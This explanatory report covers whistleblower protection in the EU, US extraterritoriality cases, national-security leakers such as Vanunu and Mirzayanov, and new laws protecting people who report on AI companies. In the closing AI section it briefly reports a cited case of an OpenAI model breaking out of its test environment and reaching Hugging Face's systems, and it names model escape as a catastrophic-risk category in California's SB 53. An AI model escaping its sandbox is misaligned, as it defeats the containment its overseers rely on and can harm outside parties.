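Whistleblower complaints to France's Defender of Rights rose by at least 73% in one year, the largest increase backed by actual numbers. The Defender, an independent official who handles complaints about public services and discrimination, partly credits greater awareness of the law. But the Defender also certifies people as whistleblowers and helps those who suffer retaliation, so some of the extra complaints may come from people who had already reported elsewhere and now needed help. The Defender is only one of 41 French authorities that can receive external reports, and no official statistics cover all of them, let alone employers' internal channels.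 Organizations that answered the EESC's questionnaire said reports to the French anti-corruption agency rose by 180% in 2024.

Latvia's 4% increase amounts to about 16 more reports. Between 45 and 50 Latvian institutions receive whistleblower reports each year, averaging eight or nine each. Latvia has compiled yearly figures since its first law took effect in 2019, so it is one of the few places where it should be possible to compare reporting before and after the country wrote the Directive into national law. But officials there said that the Directive mostly led to refinements of the existing law, so even a clear jump in 2022 would be weak evidence of what happens when a country first introduces protection.

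In Romania, the National Integrity Agency became the main external channel only in December 2022, so the doubling in 2024 is measured against the channel's first full year. Romania also changed its law in 2023 to require authorities to examine anonymous reports that contain enough information. Between 41% and 60% of the reports the agency receives are anonymous, so the new rule may account for some of the increase.

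Danish employers and unions told the EESC that the law seemed to have had little effect on total reports, because many organizations already had internal channels and workers still used older grievance procedures. Reports to the external channel rose more than two years after the law took effect, but soon after a rebranding and an advertising campaign in 2023. The authority that runs the channel attributes the rise to greater public awareness. That fits the American finding that tips to OSHA rose after press releases, although Danes might also have learned about the channel gradually without a campaign.

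### New reports or old ones with a new name?

Before the Directive, most EU countries had no general legal category of whistleblower reports to count. Suppose a food safety agency receives 200 tips a year from factory workers, and a new law requires it to register 120 of them as whistleblower reports. The national total rises by 120, even though no more workers are reporting than before.

Relabeling can also hide reports. In Latvia, an institution that receives a submission must decide whether to recognize it as a whistleblower's report. The Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA), whose members run many of the external channels, told the Commission in April 2026 that some countries don't protect people as whistleblowers if they go straight to the police or a prosecutor (NEIWA, 2026). An employee who reports a bribe that way may never appear in the whistleblowing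 statistics.

Many reports made through the new channels are not about the kind of wrongdoing the laws cover. About a fifth of reports to Denmark's external channel don't meet the law's test of seriousness, and many others are personal grievances. Some Italian volunteer organizations said that people used their whistleblowing platforms to complain about other volunteers or internal elections.

Differing rules on anonymity make the totals even harder to compare. In NEIWA's *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025), 20 of the 28 authorities that responded said their law explicitly allowed anonymous reports, and four said it forbade them. More than 80% of the reports that authorities in Greece and Sweden received were anonymous, compared with less than 20% in France, Ireland and the Netherlands. In Germany the figure was between 61% and 80%, so its total could fall by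 more than half if it stopped accepting anonymous reports.

Authorities' roles and reporting rules also differ between countries. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner mainly passes reports to the appropriate body, so two offices may record the same report. In the Netherlands, a person who wants to stay anonymous has to report through a lawyer or a confidant. Italian employers told the EESC that the national anti-corruption authority had rejected many external reports because the person hadn't tried an internal channel first, or because the subject was outside its remit. A rise in Italy's total might therefore reflect only more people misunderstanding the rules.

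To separate new reports from relabeled ones, researchers would need to count everything insiders told the same authority before and after the law, whatever the authority called it at the time. If the food agency's tips from workers rose from 200 to 260, at least some workers would be reporting to it who hadn't before. But some of the extra 60 tips might otherwise have gone to a manager or a journalist.

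### What surveys could add

In a 2017 Eurobarometer, an EU-wide opinion poll taken before the Directive and cited by the EESC, 5% of Europeans said they had experienced or witnessed corruption. Of those, 81% had not reported it, so the reporting rate was 19%. The main reason people gave for not reporting was fear of retaliation.

The poll is an imperfect baseline because it asked the general public about corruption, while the Directive protects people who learn of many kinds of wrongdoing through work. In a national sample of 1,000 people, only about 50 would have seen corruption, so the margin of error for their reporting rate would be about 11 percentage points. Asking the same question across the whole EU could reveal a smaller change, but it couldn't separate the effect of the laws from everything else that had happened since 2017.

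Evidence on awareness since transposition is thinner. In the EESC's questionnaire, 25 of 40 organizations said that awareness of how to report had grown in their country, and four said it had not. Nineteen said that reporting itself had increased, one said it had not, and 20 didn't know. These are the opinions of public authorities, unions, employers and campaign groups, not of workers who had seen wrongdoing. Thirteen were public authorities, some of which may have been judging their own work. Public awareness and trust remain low in the Czech Republic, according to VoiceGuard's *Needs Analysis*, which cites research from January 2024, five months after the Czech law took effect.

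Researchers could have used the delays in transposition to test the laws' effect. Denmark's law took effect in 2021 and Poland's only in 2024, so a survey repeated in both countries could have compared workers who had gained protection with workers who had not. Johnson and colleagues studied the American ban on retaliatory firing this way. The threshold of 50 workers offers another test. A company with 55 workers must usually have an internal channel and one with 45 need not, but the ban on retaliation applies at both. If more witnesses reported at the slightly larger companies, the channels would be the most likely reason. Both tests would need comparable data on reporting, which hardly any country collects.

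### Good coverage, weak remedies

Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor*, written with the Whistleblowing International Network, graded all 27 national whistleblower laws as they stood at the end of 2025. Lawyers and other specialists checked each law against 20 standards and gave it one point, half a point or nothing for each. The average score was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania scored highest, with 18, and Germany scored lowest, with 10.

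Countries did best on the opening provisions of a whistleblower law and worst on those that matter after an employer retaliates:

| Standard | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|
| Covers people other than employees | 94% |
| Bans many kinds of retaliation | 91% |
| Provides interim relief | 56% |
| Fully compensates the whistleblower | 50% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 41% |
| Protects reports made as part of the job | 15% |

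Fourteen countries got no points for burden of proof reversal. Some of their laws let an employer win by giving a "justified reason" for a dismissal, even if the employer found that reason in an investigation prompted by the report. The Directive instead requires the employer to prove that the dismissal was not linked to the report in any way. In five or six countries, protection begins only when an employee reports, so someone caught gathering evidence beforehand has none. According to Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026), some countries also protect only people who first report to the institution where the wrongdoing happened, although the Directive lets whistleblowers choose where to report first.

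The scores suggest that the Directive improved the law on paper. In the earlier study of 37 countries, which used a similar list of standards, the 13 EU members with comprehensive laws scored between 1 and 16. But as *Raising the Floor* acknowledges, the scores don't measure how employers, courts or witnesses behave. Romania tied for first place, yet none of the four Romanian organizations that answered the EESC's questionnaire said that reports regularly led to action. None rated internal channels as even moderately trustworthy. Some Romanian campaigners told the EESC that public employees had been better protected under the 2004 law, which let them choose freely whether to report to a manager, an authority or the press.

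*How Effective is Whistleblower Protection in the EU* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), a study by the anti-corruption organization Transparency International, examines how the laws work in practice. It draws on 19 national experts, early court cases and the record of national authorities. Nowers, who contributed to the study, summarizes its findings. Authorities are processing few formally recognized whistleblower reports. Reinstatement is rare, and compensation is often slow or capped. Minimum and maximum penalties range from €15 to €1 million, but authorities rarely impose any, and those they do impose tend to be low.

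The study attributes the small number of recognized reports to low awareness, narrow readings of the law and a lack of independent advice. Low awareness and a lack of advice keep witnesses quiet, but a narrow reading of the law can produce the same low number even when many people report, because authorities then do not recognize their reports as whistleblowing. Penalties are also rare, but this seems unlikely to mean that few employers break the law, because many authorities have no power to fine an employer for retaliation.

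The EESC's respondents were also doubtful about enforcement. Only four of the 40 thought that authorities and courts enforced the measures against retaliation to a large extent, while 14 said "to some extent", two said not at all and 13 didn't know. All nine French organizations said that the authorities and courts lacked the resources to enforce them properly. The EESC also visited Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania, and consulted 84 organizations in all. They mostly welcomed the new laws but described retaliation, long proceedings and a lack of financial help.

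### Sixteen whistleblowers and the Luxembourg result

VoiceGuard, an EU-funded project, interviewed 16 people in six countries who had reported wrongdoing since the new rules began to apply. It also held group discussions with 32 professionals, including lawyers, judges and psychologists. Many of the whistleblowers said they got no response to their reports. Several said they had been dismissed, isolated or blacklisted, and some said that a court order blocking their dismissal would have changed the outcome entirely.

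Most of the professionals wanted protection that takes effect before an employer can act, but some warned about Slovakia's experience. Slovak employers once needed the labor inspectorate's consent before taking action against a protected whistleblower. The inspectorate often knew too little about the workplace to judge cases, and a backlog built up. Slovakia created a specialized whistleblower office in 2019 to deal with these problems. The dissenters also feared that employers might have to keep paying someone for years while a dispute continued.

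Luxembourg was the exception to these bleak accounts. Thirteen of the whistleblowers answered the relevant questions in a short questionnaire:

| | Luxembourg (5 people) | Four other countries (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Said the organization handled the report professionally | 4 | 1 |
| Said the report led to concrete changes | 5 | 2 |
| Felt protected from retaliation | 3 | 1 |

VoiceGuard concludes that effective protection is achievable and that failures elsewhere come from local resistance, not from a flaw in the Directive, but five people are too few to support that conclusion. If country made no difference, at least three of the four "protected" answers would still come from Luxembourg about 12% of the time. Chance would produce the results in the other two rows less often (about 3% and 2% of the time), but those figures assume that VoiceGuard chose people at random.

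VoiceGuard found the whistleblowers through its partners' contacts, campaign groups and legal clinics, and then through people they recommended. All five in Luxembourg had used internal channels, while those in Bulgaria and Spain and most of those in the Czech Republic had reported externally because they didn't trust the internal ones. The differences between countries may therefore reflect how willing these people's employers were to listen, rather than where they lived. VoiceGuard also tried and failed to arrange a discussion with professionals in Luxembourg, who might have said whether the five cases were typical.

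VoiceGuard states that its sample isn't representative and that people with bad or unresolved experiences were more likely to take part. The sample also included only people who had reported. The interviews can show how protection fails, but not how often it fails or whether the laws persuaded anyone to report.

### Should the EU reopen the Directive?

In a 2024 report, the Commission found that many national laws fell short on which breaches they covered, who qualified for protection and how they dealt with retaliation. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reports that the Commission had taken no enforcement action over those failings by April 2026. The Commission also has to evaluate the Directive and could propose changes to it. As of April 2026, its public consultation had just closed, and Nowers expected the final evaluation by the end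 of the year.

NEIWA wants targeted amendments to the Directive. It argues that the Directive should cover serious breaches of national as well as EU law, and should explicitly include corruption, because some organizations have ignored reports of corruption on the grounds that the rules don't cover it. NEIWA also wants the Directive to require authorities to accept anonymous reports, set minimum standards for penalties, and guarantee whistleblowers legal advice and temporary financial support. The people making these proposals handle reports every day, but some of the proposals would also give their own agencies more power.

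Transparency International opposes reopening the Directive. Its *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* argues that the main weaknesses lie in national laws and their enforcement, and that a revision could undermine existing protections. The EU is trying to cut the administrative burden on businesses, and Nowers reports fears that "simplification" would weaken the Directive. A proposal to add financial support could end with fewer companies having to run internal channels. French unions and campaign groups told the EESC that they also saw a real risk in reopening the Directive.

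Which side is right depends partly on the problem. The Directive already requires burden of proof reversal, interim relief and full compensation, so the Commission could take countries that fail to provide them to court without amending it. Pressure from the EU has worked before. Romania relaxed its restrictions on anonymous reports after criticism from EU institutions and campaigners, and Slovakia's government dropped a plan to abolish its whistleblower office after the EU took enforcement action and a court suspended the plan. But the Directive doesn't require countries to accept anonymous reports or protect people who report breaches of purely national law, so enforcement can't make them do either. Those changes would require amending the Directive or persuading countries one at a time.

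Better data is the least contentious request. The Directive requires countries to send the Commission information about reports, but NEIWA says that the wording is too vague and that many countries send partial figures that cannot be compared. It wants every external channel to collect and publish the same data. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* and Transparency International also call for systematic publication. Authorities could agree on a common form without waiting for an amendment, but they would also need regular surveys of workers to show whether more witnesses are speaking up.

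## Can the law protect someone who reports their own government or employer to a foreign body?

Usually it can't. A person who reports to a foreign body is generally still subject to the courts of the country where the retaliation happens, and the foreign body has little power there. US appeals courts have refused to apply the retaliation protections in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank to employees based abroad, although US agencies pay rewards to people in other countries. If the accused is a government, secrecy laws often remove any remaining protection. The main alternative to legal protection is to leave the country, which requires another government willing to admit the whistleblower.

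### Employees abroad in US courts

Ruben Carnero, an Argentine citizen, worked in Argentina and Brazil for subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, a Massachusetts medical equipment maker. He told the parent company that some of its Latin American subsidiaries were creating false invoices and inflating their sales. He then lost his job and sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled against him in January 2006 in *Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation*, and later cases followed the same pattern.

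American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Congress did not specify whether Sarbanes-Oxley's right to sue applies abroad. But the same Act made it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense, and Congress expressly applied that ban abroad. The judges inferred that Congress did not intend the right to sue to apply there too. According to Compliance Week, they called the question "a policy choice for Congress".

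Liu Meng-Lin brought a similar claim under Dodd-Frank. He told a senior executive in China that employees of Siemens, the German engineering company, were indirectly bribing Chinese and North Korean officials. He said that Siemens demoted and then fired him for it. According to JD Supra, Liu did not claim that any of this happened in the United States. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected his claim in *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014).

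The Labor Department's review board took a different view in 2017, when it allowed a claim by a security supervisor who had worked only in Afghanistan, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Allows SOX Claim Where Foreign Whistleblower Alleged Violation of US Law*. In 2019 the board ruled in two other cases that Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply abroad, and it came to treat the employee's main place of work as the key factor.

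Christopher Garvey, an American lawyer at Morgan Stanley's Hong Kong subsidiary, lost his case under that approach. He told his superiors in New York about suspected insider trading, market manipulation and tax fraud, and traveled there to help with the company's investigation. He resigned in 2016 after a pay cut and, he says, a blunt suggestion that he look for another job. He argued that the fraud affected US markets and that managers in New York had directed the retaliation. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), the D.C. Circuit instead based its decision on where he worked and which country's law governed his contract.

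In February 2024 the appeals court for the western states reached the same result for Tayo Daramola, a Canadian who managed software projects for American colleges from his home in Montreal. FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America* records that he had supervisors in the United States and logged in to servers in California, but that his employer was Oracle's Canadian subsidiary and Canadian law governed his contract. The judges noted that every court to consider whether these two bans on retaliation apply abroad had decided they do not.

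The rule is reasonable because countries would clash constantly if each applied its employment law inside the others. It also does little harm where local law is strong. For example, an employee of an American company's French subsidiary can now use France's whistleblower law. But Hong Kong has no general whistleblower law, so Garvey had little local protection. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* calls this a gap in protection at American companies that operate in several countries. US regulators can hold such a company responsible for a fraud in its Asian office even if US whistleblower law doesn't protect the employee who exposed it.

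### Rewards cross the border

Daramola had also reported his suspicions to the SEC. Although Dodd-Frank didn't protect his job, its rewards aren't limited to employees in the United States, so he could have claimed a share of any large enough penalty the SEC collected using his information.

People abroad can earn an SEC award for a tip even though they can't sue over retaliation. The SEC explained why in September 2014, a few weeks after the Liu ruling, when it awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. It reasoned that an award depends on an enforcement case in the United States, wherever the tip came from. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program, which pays for information about terrorism and some other threats, says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people around the world since 1984.

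For someone abroad, the reward has to make up for the missing protection. The witness in the earlier example faced an expected cost of $108,000 from reporting. If she has no right to sue and a 5% chance of a reward, the reward has to be about $2.2 million just to cover that cost. She would also receive the reward years after losing her income.

Rewards are least useful to people who report on their own government. The SEC's rules deny awards to anyone who worked for a foreign government, or for one of its agencies or instrumentalities, when they learned the information. An official whose ministry took a bribe from a private company therefore could not be paid for exposing it, though an engineer at the company might be. Taking money from a foreign government could also help prosecutors at home portray a whistleblower as a spy.

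### When the accused can classify the evidence

National security is the most common reason for giving state employees weaker rights. Feinstein and colleagues, who found 14 countries with weaker protection for intelligence or law enforcement staff, also note that no EU body has authority to protect national security whistleblowers in member states. The EU's whistleblower directive describes national security as each country's "sole responsibility" and excludes reports about defense contracts that countries have exempted from EU procurement rules to protect their essential security interests. A country that extends its own law to these subjects may write special rules for them.

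The National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblower Protection Laws for Federal Employee Whistleblowers* describes a separate US system for intelligence employees. Under a 1998 law, an employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" must first go to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If it doesn't, the employee may approach the committees only with permission from the Director, whom the President appoints.

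The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, despite its name, gave employees no remedy for retaliation. President Obama banned reprisals in a 2012 directive, Congress put similar protections into law in 2014, and a 2018 law extended protection to contractors. Employees can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the head of the agency can review the panel's decision (Joseph, Poznansky and Spaniel, 2019, *National Security Whistleblower Reform is a Sticky Wicket*). Employees still can't take a retaliation claim to court.

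The CIA sent home an officer named Pars after he reported that a supervisor was needlessly endangering colleagues in a war zone. Pars sued, saying that the agency had missed its deadline for reviewing his case and denied him an appeal. According to PEN America, the CIA replied that he had no right to challenge its failure to follow the 2012 directive because the directive was not a statute. The judge agreed, and Pars later lost his job.

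Agencies can also retaliate by reopening an employee's security clearance, as the watchdog group POGO points out. Someone who needs a clearance to work can lose a career this way without being formally fired for whistleblowing. John Parkinson, an FBI whistleblower, won his dismissal case after seven years. The FBI then revoked his clearance, leaving him little choice but to retire, according to ExposeFacts' *The Myth of “Internal Channels” for National Security Whistleblowers*.

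In the best-known recent complaint, an intelligence employee reported in 2019 that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate the Biden family. The inspector general found the complaint urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Some members of Congress later tried to expose the whistleblower's identity and, according to Just Security, faced no criminal charge for doing so.

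All these routes lead to bodies within the American government. None of them would protect an intelligence officer who gave foreign inspectors classified evidence of a treaty violation, and prosecutors could charge the officer with espionage.

### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. He secretly photographed its underground plutonium plant, lost his job in 1985 and took the photographs abroad. In October 1986 London's *Sunday Times* published his account and concluded that Israel might have built as many as 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outside experts had estimated.

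A few days before publication, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to travel from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. After a closed trial, an Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988. He served 18 years, more than 11 in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the government has barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners, and courts have jailed him again for breaking those rules.

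A typical anti-retaliation law would not have helped Vanunu. Israel had none until 1997, and a ban on dismissal does not help someone who has already left the job and faces prison. These laws also generally do not protect a person who gives state secrets to a foreign newspaper. Vanunu needed immunity from prosecution and physical safety, and neither Britain nor Italy kept him safe.

No foreign body had the power to act on his report, either. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it, and international inspectors had no right to enter Dimona. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), which models a leak as a game, argues that the leak's success depends partly on whether the regulator or the wrongdoer's enforcer is more powerful. In this case there was an enforcer but no regulator. Israel kept its weapons and still neither confirms nor denies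 that it has them.

### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, and he also helped hide its work from foreign intelligence. In October 1991 he wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the weapons program was continuing while the country's leaders promised to disarm. The institute fired him a few months later. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described a new and more powerful nerve agent in the weekly *Moscow News*, and Mirzayanov also spoke to an American reporter. Soon afterward, in January 1993, Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

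Security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. His supporters argued that the charge relied on secret lists, although Russia's new constitution barred courts from applying unpublished rules. Foreign scientists and campaigners took up his case. Prosecutors dropped the charge in March 1994, after a closed trial had begun, and he later moved to the United States.

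His disclosure took far longer to change anything. The Novichok nerve agents he had helped to expose were not on the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals when the treaty took effect in 1997. In 2018 someone used one of these agents to poison a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The treaty's members added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019, 27 years after the *Moscow News* article.

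A whistleblower law might have helped Mirzayanov challenge his dismissal, but his bigger problem was the secrecy charge. A defense in criminal law would have been more useful. The law professor Yochai Benkler has proposed a "Public Accountability Defense" in the United States for people who leak national security information that challenges systemic practices. The whistleblower would still have to persuade a court in the state they had accused, which could be very hard in a closed trial.

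Politics probably explains the difference between the two men's fates better than law does. In 1994 Russia wanted Western money and approval, and Mirzayanov's supporters could make his trial embarrassing. Israel's allies were reluctant to discuss its nuclear weapons. A future whistleblower couldn't count on the same luck as Mirzayanov.

### Asylum, extradition and relocation

Asylum is the most obvious protection for someone in Vanunu's position, but under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee must be outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution for one of five reasons, including political opinion. Exposing official corruption can count as expressing a political opinion. But governments often treat a trial for breaking an ordinary secrecy law as prosecution rather than persecution, so an insider can't know in advance whether a claim will succeed.

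Vanunu again failed to meet the requirement to be abroad when he sought asylum in Norway after his release. The Norwegian government refused because he had applied from outside Norway, but he could not apply from inside because Israel would not let him leave.

Protection from the governments most willing to shelter a whistleblower may also make the report look suspicious. Edward Snowden, a contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, got stuck in a Moscow airport after the United States canceled his passport. Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship, and critics have used his life there to discredit him.

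A country can also refuse to extradite a whistleblower. Many extradition treaties exempt political offenses, which courts have traditionally taken to include treason and espionage. Refusal protects the person only from being returned through legal channels. Vanunu's captors seized him without requesting extradition, and this did not stop his trial.

Relocation programs go further because they can move a person before the accused government acts. Some countries have agreements with the International Criminal Court to take in witnesses at risk. US law lets the CIA bring up to 100 people a year, including family members, into the country for national security reasons, regardless of the usual immigration rules. These programs are discretionary, so a would-be whistleblower has no right to a place.

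In November 2002 the UN Security Council authorized its weapons inspectors to interview Iraqis outside Iraq and to help their families travel with them. The inspectors had not taken anyone abroad for an interview when they withdrew in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. Their chief, Hans Blix, was wary of the idea, partly because Iraq could punish relatives who stayed behind. Even if a scientist's immediate family left with her, her parents and siblings probably would not.

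In the earlier model, these measures mostly reduce L, the loss from retaliation. Someone who would otherwise face 18 years in prison might instead lose a career, a home and contact with most of their relatives. That is a much smaller loss, but still larger than most of the employees in the earlier studies faced.

### International bodies

Nearly every country has joined the UN Convention against Corruption, but it guarantees whistleblowers little. Under its terms, each country "shall consider" measures to protect people who report corruption to the competent authorities, so a government can comply by considering such measures and rejecting them. The Convention also encourages countries to make agreements for relocating witnesses. But it covers only corruption and leaves protection to national law, which the people accused may control.

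The EU has come closest to protecting people who report across borders. Its directive requires member states to protect people who report wrongdoing, such as fraud involving the EU's budget, to EU institutions, whether or not they are EU citizens. A Hungarian official could in principle report her own ministry to the EU's anti-fraud office and claim protection in a Hungarian court. If Hungarian law didn't provide that protection, the European Commission could take Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice. This works only because the member states have agreed to obey that court, and the protection doesn't extend to national security matters.

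Constantin Bucur, who worked for Romania's intelligence service, held a press conference in 1996 to reveal illegal wiretapping. A Romanian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated his freedom of expression and awarded him compensation. The ruling shows that an outside court can examine whether a government's national security claim is justified, but it came almost 17 years after Bucur's disclosure.

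International organizations have a mixed record of protecting their own whistleblowers. They generally have immunity from national courts, so an employee who suffers retaliation must rely on the organization's internal system. James Wasserstrom, an American working for the UN in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption in 2007, and UN police later detained him and searched his home. A UN judge ruled in his favor in 2012 and then awarded him $65,000, much less than he had asked for. The UN's appeals tribunal overturned the ruling in 2014.

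In 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities an internal report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers. The UN suspended him the next year for leaking it. Within weeks, a UN tribunal ordered the suspension lifted, and investigators eventually cleared him. French judges later closed the abuse case without trying any soldiers. Kompass had more legal protection than Vanunu or Mirzayanov, since a tribunal could order his employer to take him back, but he still resigned in 2016.

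Two cases can't show how the UN treats most whistleblowers. But they suggest that an international agency may struggle to protect people from its own retaliation, which matters if insiders are to rely on it for protection from its member states.

### Could harsh punishment make whistleblowers more believable?

The political scientist Michael Joseph argues in *National Security Whistleblowing* (2018) that democracies may have a good reason to punish national security whistleblowers. He says that rewards and punishments usually depend on whether a report turns out to be true, but if secrecy prevents anyone from checking, a law that protects honest whistleblowers must also protect liars. A severe penalty for everyone who comes forward may then deter the liars and leave only people who feel strongly enough to accept the punishment.

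Suppose ten insiders have seen a serious abuse and would each accept up to four years in prison to expose it. Another 30 are tempted to invent one, out of spite or a wish for attention, but would accept no more than a year. If there is no penalty, all 40 come forward and only a quarter are telling the truth. If the sentence is two years, only the honest ten come forward and the public can believe them, but if it is five years, nobody comes forward.

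As Joseph acknowledges, the example also shows that no single penalty suits every abuse. An honest insider who has seen a smaller abuse might be willing to serve only 18 months in prison to report it, so the two-year sentence would silence her.

Joseph planned to test part of this with an online survey of 300 American adults. One group would read about leakers who went to prison, another about leakers who escaped punishment, and a third about neither. Everyone would then estimate what percentage of whistleblowers tell the truth. Joseph predicted more trust among people who had read about harsh punishments, although a sign error in the registration's formula implies less. The registration contains no results. The survey could show only whether punishment makes the public trust whistleblowers more, not whether it deters liars.

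Joseph, Michael Poznansky and William Spaniel published the finished paper, *Shooting the Messenger*, in the *Journal of Politics* in 2022. In their 2019 article, Joseph and colleagues had used the argument to explain why Congress keeps failing to give intelligence employees a safe way to report outside the executive branch. To check each allegation, investigators would need the secrets that the executive wants to keep. The researchers conclude that reform is possible only if the government radically changes how it handles classified information.

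Other writers give more weight to what secrecy hides, though not in reply to Joseph. In Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of “Going Public”* (2019), the economist Christopher Coyne argues that Congress can't supervise an intelligence agency well when the agency controls the information Congress sees. Overseers may also prefer to protect the agency. The Knight First Amendment Institute credits unauthorized disclosures with significant changes to US policy on interrogation, detention, surveillance and killing. If so, harsh penalties do serious harm when they keep people silent, because some of those abuses would have continued for much longer without the disclosures.

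*Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* takes a position between these views. It would justify leaks that clearly reveal wrongdoing and an immediate, serious threat to the public, provided that the official tries to limit the damage to national security. The official must also come forward by name, so that others can judge whether bias affected the disclosure. Being named gives the public some of the reassurance that Joseph wants from punishment, but the official loses anonymity, which may be their only protection.

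Joseph's argument depends on honest insiders caring more about speaking than liars do. That may often hold when the liars want attention, but someone working for a hostile government might accept a long prison sentence to spread a damaging falsehood. The argument also assumes that a government sets the penalty in the public interest. A government with something to hide would choose the five-year sentence in the example, because it silences everyone.

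Claims about secret programs can sometimes be checked. Before the *Sunday Times* published Vanunu's story, it had a nuclear physicist question him for days and examine his photographs. The inspector general who received the Ukraine complaint had the clearance to assess it. Inspectors with access to a weapons site could likewise check reports of treaty violations, and the more they can check, the weaker the case for punishing everyone who speaks.

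## What protects people who report on AI companies today?

California and the European Union protect some people who report on AI companies, but their laws don't cover many of the people who might discover a danger. California's law, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a risk of catastrophe, even if their company has broken no law. The EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. A broader US federal bill does not appear to have passed. There seem to be no public figures yet on whether any of these rules have led more people to report.

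### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. LawAI, an AI law research institute, quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Most private employees in the United States are protected from retaliation only if their report concerns a breach of law. Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If no law requires better safeguards, an employee who warns a regulator hasn't reported a violation, and the company may be free to fire her.

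Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a real case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it's unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government of that danger beforehand.

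Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken. They can also make the dangerous practice illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers it. California has done some of both, while the EU relies mainly on the new legal duties in the AI Act.

| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees, but only some safety staff for dangers that break no law | Breaches of law, catastrophic risks | Managers who can act, state and federal authorities | Damages, legal fees, temporary court orders |
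| New York | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| European Union | People with work ties to the company, including contractors and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Set by each country's law |
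| Federal bill (proposed) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a danger | Managers who can act, regulators, Congress | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

New York's general labor law protects whistleblowers in every industry. The state's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower section of its own, but it gives AI developers new safety and reporting duties from January 2027. Employees will be able to report breaches of those duties under the labor law.

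### California's two levels of protection

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only one above the revenue threshold. The list has probably grown since then, as companies have trained newer models.

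California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee of these companies who reports a breach of law, including SB 53. Only a "covered employee" is also protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. LawAI thinks it could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. Courts may have to decide, and until they do, an employee can't be sure whether she is covered.

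The danger must also come from a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. So the risk that criminals will direct a model to attack hospitals generally doesn't qualify, even if more than 50 patients might die. LawAI fears that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can reliably tell whether a new kind of risk would kill 40 people or 60. But a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so she doesn't have to prove how many people it would harm.

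The law is stronger on what happens after retaliation. Its whistleblower section, available on FindLaw, reverses the burden of proof in the same way as the law for US federal employees. It also offers more than most whistleblower laws while a case is pending. A judge can grant interim relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. An order granting this relief stays in force during an appeal.

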